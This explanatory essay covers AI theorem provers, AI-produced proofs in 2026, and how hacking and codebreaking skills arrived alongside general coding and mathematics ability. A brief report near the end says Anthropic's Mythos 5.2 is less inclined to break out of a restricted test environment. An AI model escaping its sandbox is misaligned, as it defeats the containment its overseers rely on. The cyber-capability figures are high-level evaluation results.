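The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical writing, which it went through roughly 50 times. The researchers also call this data a broad web corpus, so it probably contained a lot of ordinary language. They then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing the state of a proof with the tactic a human author used next.

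These examples taught the network to write Lean, but it needed far more problems to practise on than people had formalised. To produce more, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to translate problems into Lean, using about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. They then improved the translator in rounds. When a good translation of a problem already existed, AlphaProof tried to prove that Gemini's version was equivalent, and the versions it proved equivalent became new training examples. The finished translator turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

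On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, the translator was right on its first attempt 60% of the time, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Its errors did little harm in training, because a wrong translation is usually still a meaningful statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

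In the main stage of training, AlphaProof repeatedly picked a statement and searched for a proof or a disproof. At each point in the search it chose the tactic *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *p*(*a*) × √*N* / (*n*(*a*) + 1)

*Q*(*a*) is higher when the tactic seems to lead to a short proof, and *p*(*a*) is the adjusted probability that the network gives the tactic. *N* is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this point, *n*(*a*) is the number of times it has tried this one, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. A tactic with a probability of 0.6 and 59 tries gets a bonus of 0.6 × 10 / 60, or 0.1. An untried tactic with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1. The search will try the second tactic next unless the first tactic's *Q* is more than 0.9 higher.

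When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest. Lean checks the result. The network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs, along with some human examples from Mathlib, but not on failed attempts. As it improves, it can prove or disprove harder statements, and these results become new training examples.

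The general model used about 100,000 TPU-days to translate the problems, more than the roughly 80,000 used in the main reinforcement learning stage. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof continues to train on the problem itself. Gemini generates simplified, generalised and other related versions of it, over repeated rounds that produce hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants until it can prove the original. On 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. With 500 TPU-days of this extra training, it solved 58.3%.

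At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of those. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong candidates on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on a third. It then proved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of training on each. Together with the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

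Gemini translated practice problems, wrote variants and guessed answers. It did not choose the tactics, and AlphaProof's network did not start from Gemini's weights. The network is therefore a narrow model that a general one helped to train. Someone who obtained a copy would have a program that proposes steps in Lean, although it may also have kept some programming knowledge from its pretraining on code.

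### Provers with and without a general starting point

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, needed even less from general models because its developers could generate its training data with a program. The program draws random figures, deduces facts about them by fixed rules, and traces which parts of the figure each fact's proof uses. Some of these parts, such as an extra midpoint, appear in the proof but not in the statement of the fact. Thinking of such additions is the creative step in many geometry proofs. A language model with 151 million parameters learned to propose them by training on 100 million synthetic proofs and no human text.

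On 30 IMO geometry problems, the rule-based program solved 14 by itself, 15 when GPT-4 proposed the additions, and 25 when the specially trained model proposed them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current general model might do much better. But the comparison shows that a very small narrow model could be better at this step than the leading general model of the time.

An experiment with AlphaGeometry 2 came closer to a controlled test of what pretraining contributes. It compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on synthetic geometry proofs, one from scratch and one that had already learned from mathematical text. The pretrained model had a lower error at first, but the two had reached about the same level after 200 billion tokens. In geometry, pretraining seems to save time without making the final model much better. Because the pretraining was on mathematical text, the experiment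 doesn't directly measure the value of knowing about law or medicine, but it gives no reason to expect that such knowledge would help.

Most later provers have started from language models. The table lists what each system started from, how its developers trained it further and one of its main results.

| System | Starting model and size | Added training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | None; 151 million parameters | 100 million synthetic proofs | 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems |
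| AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini; 3 billion in the test of pretraining | A larger set of synthetic proofs | 42 of 50 IMO geometry problems |
| AlphaProof | Own model of code and mathematics; 3 billion | Mathlib, then its own proofs | 58.3% of 258 other IMO problems |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-V3; 671 billion | Proofs assembled from smaller steps, then reinforcement learning | 88.9% on miniF2F |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3; 32 billion | Synthetic problems of rising difficulty, with practice in correcting errors | 90.4% on miniF2F |
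| Seed-Prover 1.5 | ByteDance language model | Reinforcement learning, including the use of tools | 11 of 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest |
| Aristotle | Fine-tuned language model | Proof search combined with informal reasoning | Gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO |

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports the results for Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aristotle. Their developers, ByteDance and Harmonic respectively, have published less about their starting models than the other developers have.

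These scores come from different tests. AlphaProof scored 99.6% on a corrected version of MiniF2F, which consists of high-school contest problems. The Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, is harder. On one set of Putnam problems, Hubert and colleagues report 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 27.9% for AlphaProof with two TPU-minutes per problem, rising to 56.1% with its longest training. DeepSeek's network has more than 200 times as many parameters as AlphaProof's. So a large general starting model does not replace practice with a proof checker, at least at this level. However, Google DeepMind used far more computing power for that practice than most groups have available.

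### Starting weights, translation and planning

The evidence that developers could do without a general model is strongest for the starting weights. AlphaGeometry learned only from synthetic proofs, and AlphaProof started from a small model of code and mathematics. Size also matters less than one might expect. A version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is more than 80 times larger. But Goedel-Prover-V2 started from Qwen3, a general model. A convincing test would train two Lean provers in the same way until both stopped improving, one starting from a general model and the other from a model trained only on mathematics.

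Translating informal mathematics is harder without a general model. A contest problem may describe a snail crossing a board or a tournament between friends, and the translator has to understand what the words imply. Human experts translated the problems at the 2024 IMO, but they failed to formalise one of the combinatorics problems within the first day. Experts also wrote 2,500 translations for AlphaProof, and covering the million problems that Gemini translated would have taken them 400 times as much work. The provers in the table provide no evidence that a small translator trained from scratch could replace Gemini.

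However, a developer needs this help only while building the training set. Once the formal problems exist, anyone can train a prover on them without using a general model. Programs can also create some new problems by changing the assumptions or goals of existing ones. AlphaProof's developers used this method alongside variants generated by Gemini. The finished prover need not have any general ability, even if a general model helped create its training data.

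High-level planning is different because a system needs it for every hard problem. DeepSeek's developers had the general model DeepSeek-V3 break a theorem into smaller claims, and a prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove each one. Aristotle also reasons informally before it searches for a formal proof. In AlphaProof, the problem variants that Gemini generates partly serve as planning, since a good variant may be a useful intermediate step.

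AlphaProof shows that search and practice can replace much of this planning in contest algebra and number theory. It solved 72.6% of past IMO problems in algebra and 75.7% in number theory, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. This may be because combinatorics problems often depend on inventing an unusual construction, but poor translations in training could also explain part of the gap. Hubert and colleagues also point out that contest problems use a fixed set of known concepts. Research mathematicians have to add new ones, and AlphaProof's reward, which favours short proofs of given statements, does not encourage this.

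A human mathematician could supply the plan instead. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes two experts working with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and one mathematician guiding another system through a result in mathematical physics over ten days. This division of work would keep a prover narrow, but progress would depend on how many experts are available, as it does when scientists work with AlphaFold.

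### General models overtake specialised provers

General models improved so quickly that part of the AlphaProof paper was out of date when it appeared in November 2025. The paper describes the IMO as having so far remained out of reach for language models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both announced gold-medal scores at that July's contest. Their models solved five of the six problems within the normal time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Google DeepMind specialised a version of Gemini for mathematics by training it further on mathematical reasoning and giving it a collection of good solutions. The news agency AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO.

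General models also became good at writing Lean. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a specialist in software verification was surprised to find that Claude Code, a general programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps, although it still needed a person to manage the project. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Claude Code tools for working with Lean, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained for formal proof. The result shows that a developer can reach this level without training a separate prover. It doesn't show that the general agent was better, because the difference was only one problem and the two systems had different computing budgets.

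This is some evidence that programming and formal mathematics are bundled. Lean is a programming language, so writing a proof in it involves much of the same work as writing other software, including reading error messages and looking up library functions. A company that improves a programming agent may therefore get a better theorem prover without aiming for one.

In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic asked Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. A team of Claude agents worked largely on its own for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic describes this as new verification rather than new mathematics. But it involved, on a much larger scale, the kind of translation that AlphaProof had needed Gemini for.

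### Who or what found the proofs of 2026

General models have also produced new mathematics. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. Several other mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The year's first solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it, one of the versions of the problem that the prize rules allow.

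The proof came from a large team of agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem. After one group of nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also had its coding agent, Codex, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used some 130 billion tokens.

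OpenAI compares the model with its general model GPT-6 Astra and says the result indicates what to expect from upcoming models. The model therefore seems to be a general one rather than a dedicated prover, although OpenAI doesn't disclose in the announcement how much of its training was in mathematics. Lean was used only after the agents had found the argument, when GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and check it.

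Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they mostly used Claude and Codex, with Codex running mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their approach drew on ideas from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that Lean confirmed Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof even though the models' English explanation was barely readable. The two then had to work through the proof step by step to understand it.

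In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the harder case in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released.

Researchers have applied both narrow and general AI to matrix multiplication. In 2022, a narrow system related to AlphaZero discovered faster ways to multiply matrices. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^2.25, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Lean has also checked proofs in an internal Claude model's work on lattice cryptography, so the same mathematical skills have uses in computer security.

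### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of checking

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026. By his account, he first directed the work at a simpler setting, then moved it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas (summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Claude contributed a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude is a general model, but an expert guided it for months.

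Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between the proof and OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. A general model can therefore do some original mathematics with very little guidance, but the hardest result of the year still involved a strong number theorist. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge succeeded through both skill in using AI and access to better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributed.

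Lean had a much larger part in this proof than in the Navier–Stokes one. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no person could have checked in a reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

Their procedure shows how much care an AI-written proof requires even with an automatic checker. They confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was correct, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Someone then wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that. They then ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on a copy of the proof that could not execute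 any code. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. These precautions guard against mistranslation, malicious code and bugs in Lean, any of which could also corrupt the reward if a developer trained a system against a single checker.

Mathematicians can rely on a verified proof from a general model even if they don't trust the model, which makes general models more useful in mathematics than in fields without such a check. But although Lean can establish that a theorem is true, it has no effect on what else the model that proved it can do.

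The results of 2026 suggest that general models are currently the best route to new mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that general models are the only route. Leading companies have spent far more on general models than on dedicated provers, and nobody has published a comparison in which a narrow prover had the same computing power and expert help as OpenAI's agents or Alpöge's Claude. According to a mathematician whom Torres cites, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A narrow system would have to learn all of that too, but the material lies entirely within mathematics.

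General models may also be ending the shortage of formal proofs that made provers depend on them. AlphaProof had only 300,000 human examples from Mathlib to imitate, so its developers had to generate the rest of its practice material. Claude has now helped write 17 million lines of Lean for one theorem and has also formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers could use proofs like these to train a prover without any ordinary text. The proofs may be too long or too oddly organised to be good training data, but a developer could check by training a small model on them and testing it on theorems from other areas of mathematics.

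## Hazardous skills that arrived with coding and mathematics

As general models became better at programming, they also became much better at attacking computer systems. An attacker usually first finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw that could let someone misuse a program, and then builds an exploit, which takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders also search for vulnerabilities. They have less use for exploits, although building one can confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

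### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but gave it only to selected companies and software developers because it was so good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

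The improvement over earlier models was abrupt. Anthropic gave its models a set of known flaws in the web browser Firefox and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models searched about 1,000 open-source projects for new flaws. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, but Mythos Preview did so ten times, all in fully updated software. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning, so the model can replace some expertise as well as save experts time.

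The claim about training is the company's own account, and no controlled experiment backs it up. Even if the model was "not explicitly trained" in hacking, it could still have learned about it, because public writing about software includes many descriptions of old flaws, and finding out why a program crashes is an ordinary part of programming.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave both models a set of expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the earlier GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas like autonomy and programming. However, AISI tests finished models,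 so its scores can't show which part of the training produced these skills.

The pace of progress fits AISI's interpretation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that could handle 16-minute tasks would have a successor *t* months later that could handle tasks of

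16 × 2^(*t* / 4.7) minutes

or about an hour and a half after one year. Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. If hacking skill follows from programming skill, the two should advance at about the same pace, and they did. They would also do so if companies worked equally hard on both.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend, but AISI can't say by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them.

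### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one scale. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models level because they used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In AISI's later results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5.

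Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving defenders up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview, so much of the rise may have come from more searching. The startup AISLE says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily inspected library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

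Models had therefore probably been getting better at finding flaws for some time, whereas their ability to build exploits improved suddenly. Gradual general improvement could cause such a jump, because an exploit requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 36% of the time. A developer who watched only the final success rate would have little warning of the jump.

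### The Claude Opus models as a near-experiment

Anthropic's Opus models come closer to an experiment, because the company tried to hold back their hacking skills while improving them at other work. With Opus 4.7, it tried to reduce these skills during training. The model passed 48.6% of AISI's expert tasks, well below Mythos Preview, but measuring the effect of this intervention would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without it.

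Anthropic then withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, as Quartz (2026) reports. The table compares these two models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed:

share = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
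|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a vulnerability found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox: trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model searches open-source software for flaws without hints about where they are. The Firefox test and ExploitBench both start from known flaws. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out an attack with several dependent stages. Anthropic ran all four tests with its safeguards turned off.

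Anthropic deliberately trained neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet the share of Firefox trials that ended in a working exploit rose sixfold from the first model to the second. This is the clearest case of a hazardous skill improving without direct training.

Opus 5 lagged behind Mythos 5 in turning flaws into exploits. On OSS-Fuzz, it took full control of four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. If the difference is real, Opus 5 gained nearly all of the skill that defenders most need and much less of the skill that attackers need. That would be a partial success for selective advancement, even though both skills improved.

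But the 99% figure for finding flaws probably overstates how close the two models are. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a later and stronger model, scored 78.7% on the same test. All three models therefore scored within 1.3 points of one another, even though they differ considerably in their ability to build exploits. The test may have a practical ceiling near 80%, in which case it can't measure differences between strong models.

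The gap looks smaller in AISI's network simulations than in the exploit tests. An early version of Opus 5 completed one simulation, "The Last Ones," in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. No model has completed a similar simulation with basic defences. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but it completed fewer steps on average. In a simulated industrial plant, only Mythos Preview has succeeded, in three of ten attempts. AISI judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they have access.

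These results are less precise than the ones in the table. Eight successes in ten attempts could come from a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The simulated networks also contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need a difficult exploit to get through them. CyScenarioBench, where Opus 5 did much worse than Mythos 5, includes defensive monitoring that responds to the attack, while AISI's simulations have no active defenders. Opus 5's weakness at building exploits may therefore protect well-defended organisations more than poorly defended ones.

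### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may be due mostly to model size rather than cyber training. Mythos 5 is probably the larger model. Anthropic doesn't publish sizes, but it charges twice as much for its newest Mythos model as for its newest Opus model. A larger model should do better at most tasks, including hacking.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests how much general capability contributes to cyber skill. Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, yet it produced 97 more complete exploits on ExploitBench than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 produced only 33 more than Opus 5, so general improvements could account for that gap. On CyScenarioBench, however, Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 13 points, while Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 9.

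Synthetic training data also complicates the comparison. Part of the training data for Opus 5 came from other models. If one of them was a Mythos model, Opus 5 may have gained some of its hacking skill by imitating that model, as a student network learns from a teacher in distillation. Even solutions to ordinary programming problems could pass on useful ways of investigating a fault. The rise in hacking skill between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would then overstate how much comes from general training alone.

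The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic gave Mythos 5 explicit cyber training. Withholding such training from Opus 5 could explain some of the gap only if Mythos 5 received it, and Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview did not. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on another exploit test, Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but falls behind with six. Opus 5 may lack specific practice, or it may be worse at making continued progress on any long task.

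Anthropic could separate these explanations by training two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one would practise cybersecurity tasks. The difference in their hacking skill would measure what the practice adds, and the skill of the copy without that practice would measure what comes with general training.

### From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2

Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, two months after Opus 5, and caught up with Mythos 5.1, equalling or beating it on every cyber test that Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 had produced working Firefox exploits in 98% of trials. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, Mythos 5.1 61.7% and Opus 5 53.0%, according to 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July, so the two sets of results must use different versions of the test or different ways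 of running it, and scores are comparable only within the same set.

If Anthropic also avoided cyber training for Opus 5.5, then two months of general progress made up for whatever Opus 5 had lacked. If it resumed that training, Opus 5.5 provides little evidence about bundling. Either way, a mid-priced Anthropic model now has hacking skills that the company had limited to a few trusted partners in the spring, and Anthropic blocks most users from using them.

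The same thing is happening to cheaper models. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 did better than Anthropic's flagship model on a test of agentic programming and was the first Sonnet model to come with cyber safeguards.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November release is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but less inclined to break out of a restricted test environment. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in much older models. The models' knowledge of hazardous subjects rose with their general capability, but their behaviour often did not follow it. Training a model to misuse a skill less often may be easier than training it without the skill, but this approach offers little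 protection once someone else controls the model.

Other companies' models have acquired these skills too. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, could also build complete exploits on its own. In the meantime, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Their head start was roughly the kind Bostrom wanted for defensive technology, but it lasted only a few months, and a vulnerability remains dangerous until somebody fixes it.

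### Mathematics and codebreaking

Mathematics has a hazardous side as well, because encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so governments have begun moving to systems based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, each of which can be reached by combining a few fixed steps *b*₁ to *b*ₙ in whole-number amounts *z*₁ to *z*ₙ:

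point = *z*₁*b*₁ + *z*₂*b*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*b*ₙ

One hard problem is to find the point closest to the start, other than the start itself. This is easy in two dimensions. If the steps are (5, 3) and (8, 5), taking the first step forwards five times and the second backwards three times leads to (1, 0), which is as close as possible. In hundreds of dimensions, the number of combinations is enormous. Many practical systems use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient but might also help an attacker.

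On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The proofs have been checked in Lean.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*. When *n* is 256, for example, *n*³ is about 17 million, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 18 billion billion, and 2^*n* has 78 digits. The middle figure illustrates quasi-polynomial growth and is not the attack's actual running time.

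The attack is an advance in codebreaking, but it does not yet threaten the systems people are adopting. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American lattice-based standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. NIST, the US standards agency, said three days after the papers appeared that it remained confident in its standards.

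The four papers are weaker evidence of transfer than the Opus scores, since a discovery does not show which training made it possible. They show, though, how hard it would be to separate useful mathematics from hazardous mathematics. Hacking is at least partly distinct from ordinary programming, and Opus 5 was not quite as good at one as at the other. But an attack on a lattice system and a proof that the system is secure are both mathematics. Even a prover trained only on formal mathematics would learn some of the algebra and number theory that codebreakers use. It would be less able than a general model to write the software for an attack, but a person or another model could write it.

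The same kind of work can also reassure people. Some widely used American encryption standards contain numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model traced the numbers in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a secret weakness much less plausible. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

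In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that there are also unpublished discoveries, separate from the published lattice work, about encryption now in use.

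The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause would stop the two companies from looking for new weaknesses, but their models would still have the mathematical skill, and other developers could still train models with the same skill.

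## Whether autonomy rises with knowledge and reasoning

A model that knows how to attack a network is more dangerous if it can carry out the whole attack without help. A developer might therefore accept a model with broad scientific knowledge as long as it had little agency. Whether anyone can build such a model depends on where agency comes from. Tests of knowledge can't show where it comes from, because an exam question ends with one answer, while an agent's task may take hundreds of actions.

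### Measuring autonomy by task length

The most common measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in a collection would take a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, METR's curve for the results is roughly

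chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h* / *t*)))

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because it wants tasks whose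 later steps depend on earlier ones.

Small gains in reliability at each step add up over a long task, as they do in building exploits. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138. Halving a model's error rate could therefore double its horizon without any new type of skill.

Recent time horizons are long but very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

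The rate of growth is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the amount of progress a doubling represents varies along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

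### Where autonomy lags behind knowledge

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, which put them about two years behind, though they grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

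Models that could answer hard science questions often failed at a few minutes of ordinary computer work. This is good evidence that autonomy can lag well behind knowledge, but the cause may have been trouble using the interface rather than poor planning. On one of the computer tests, the developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that this explains the failures on the other test, in which models could read the contents of a web page as text.

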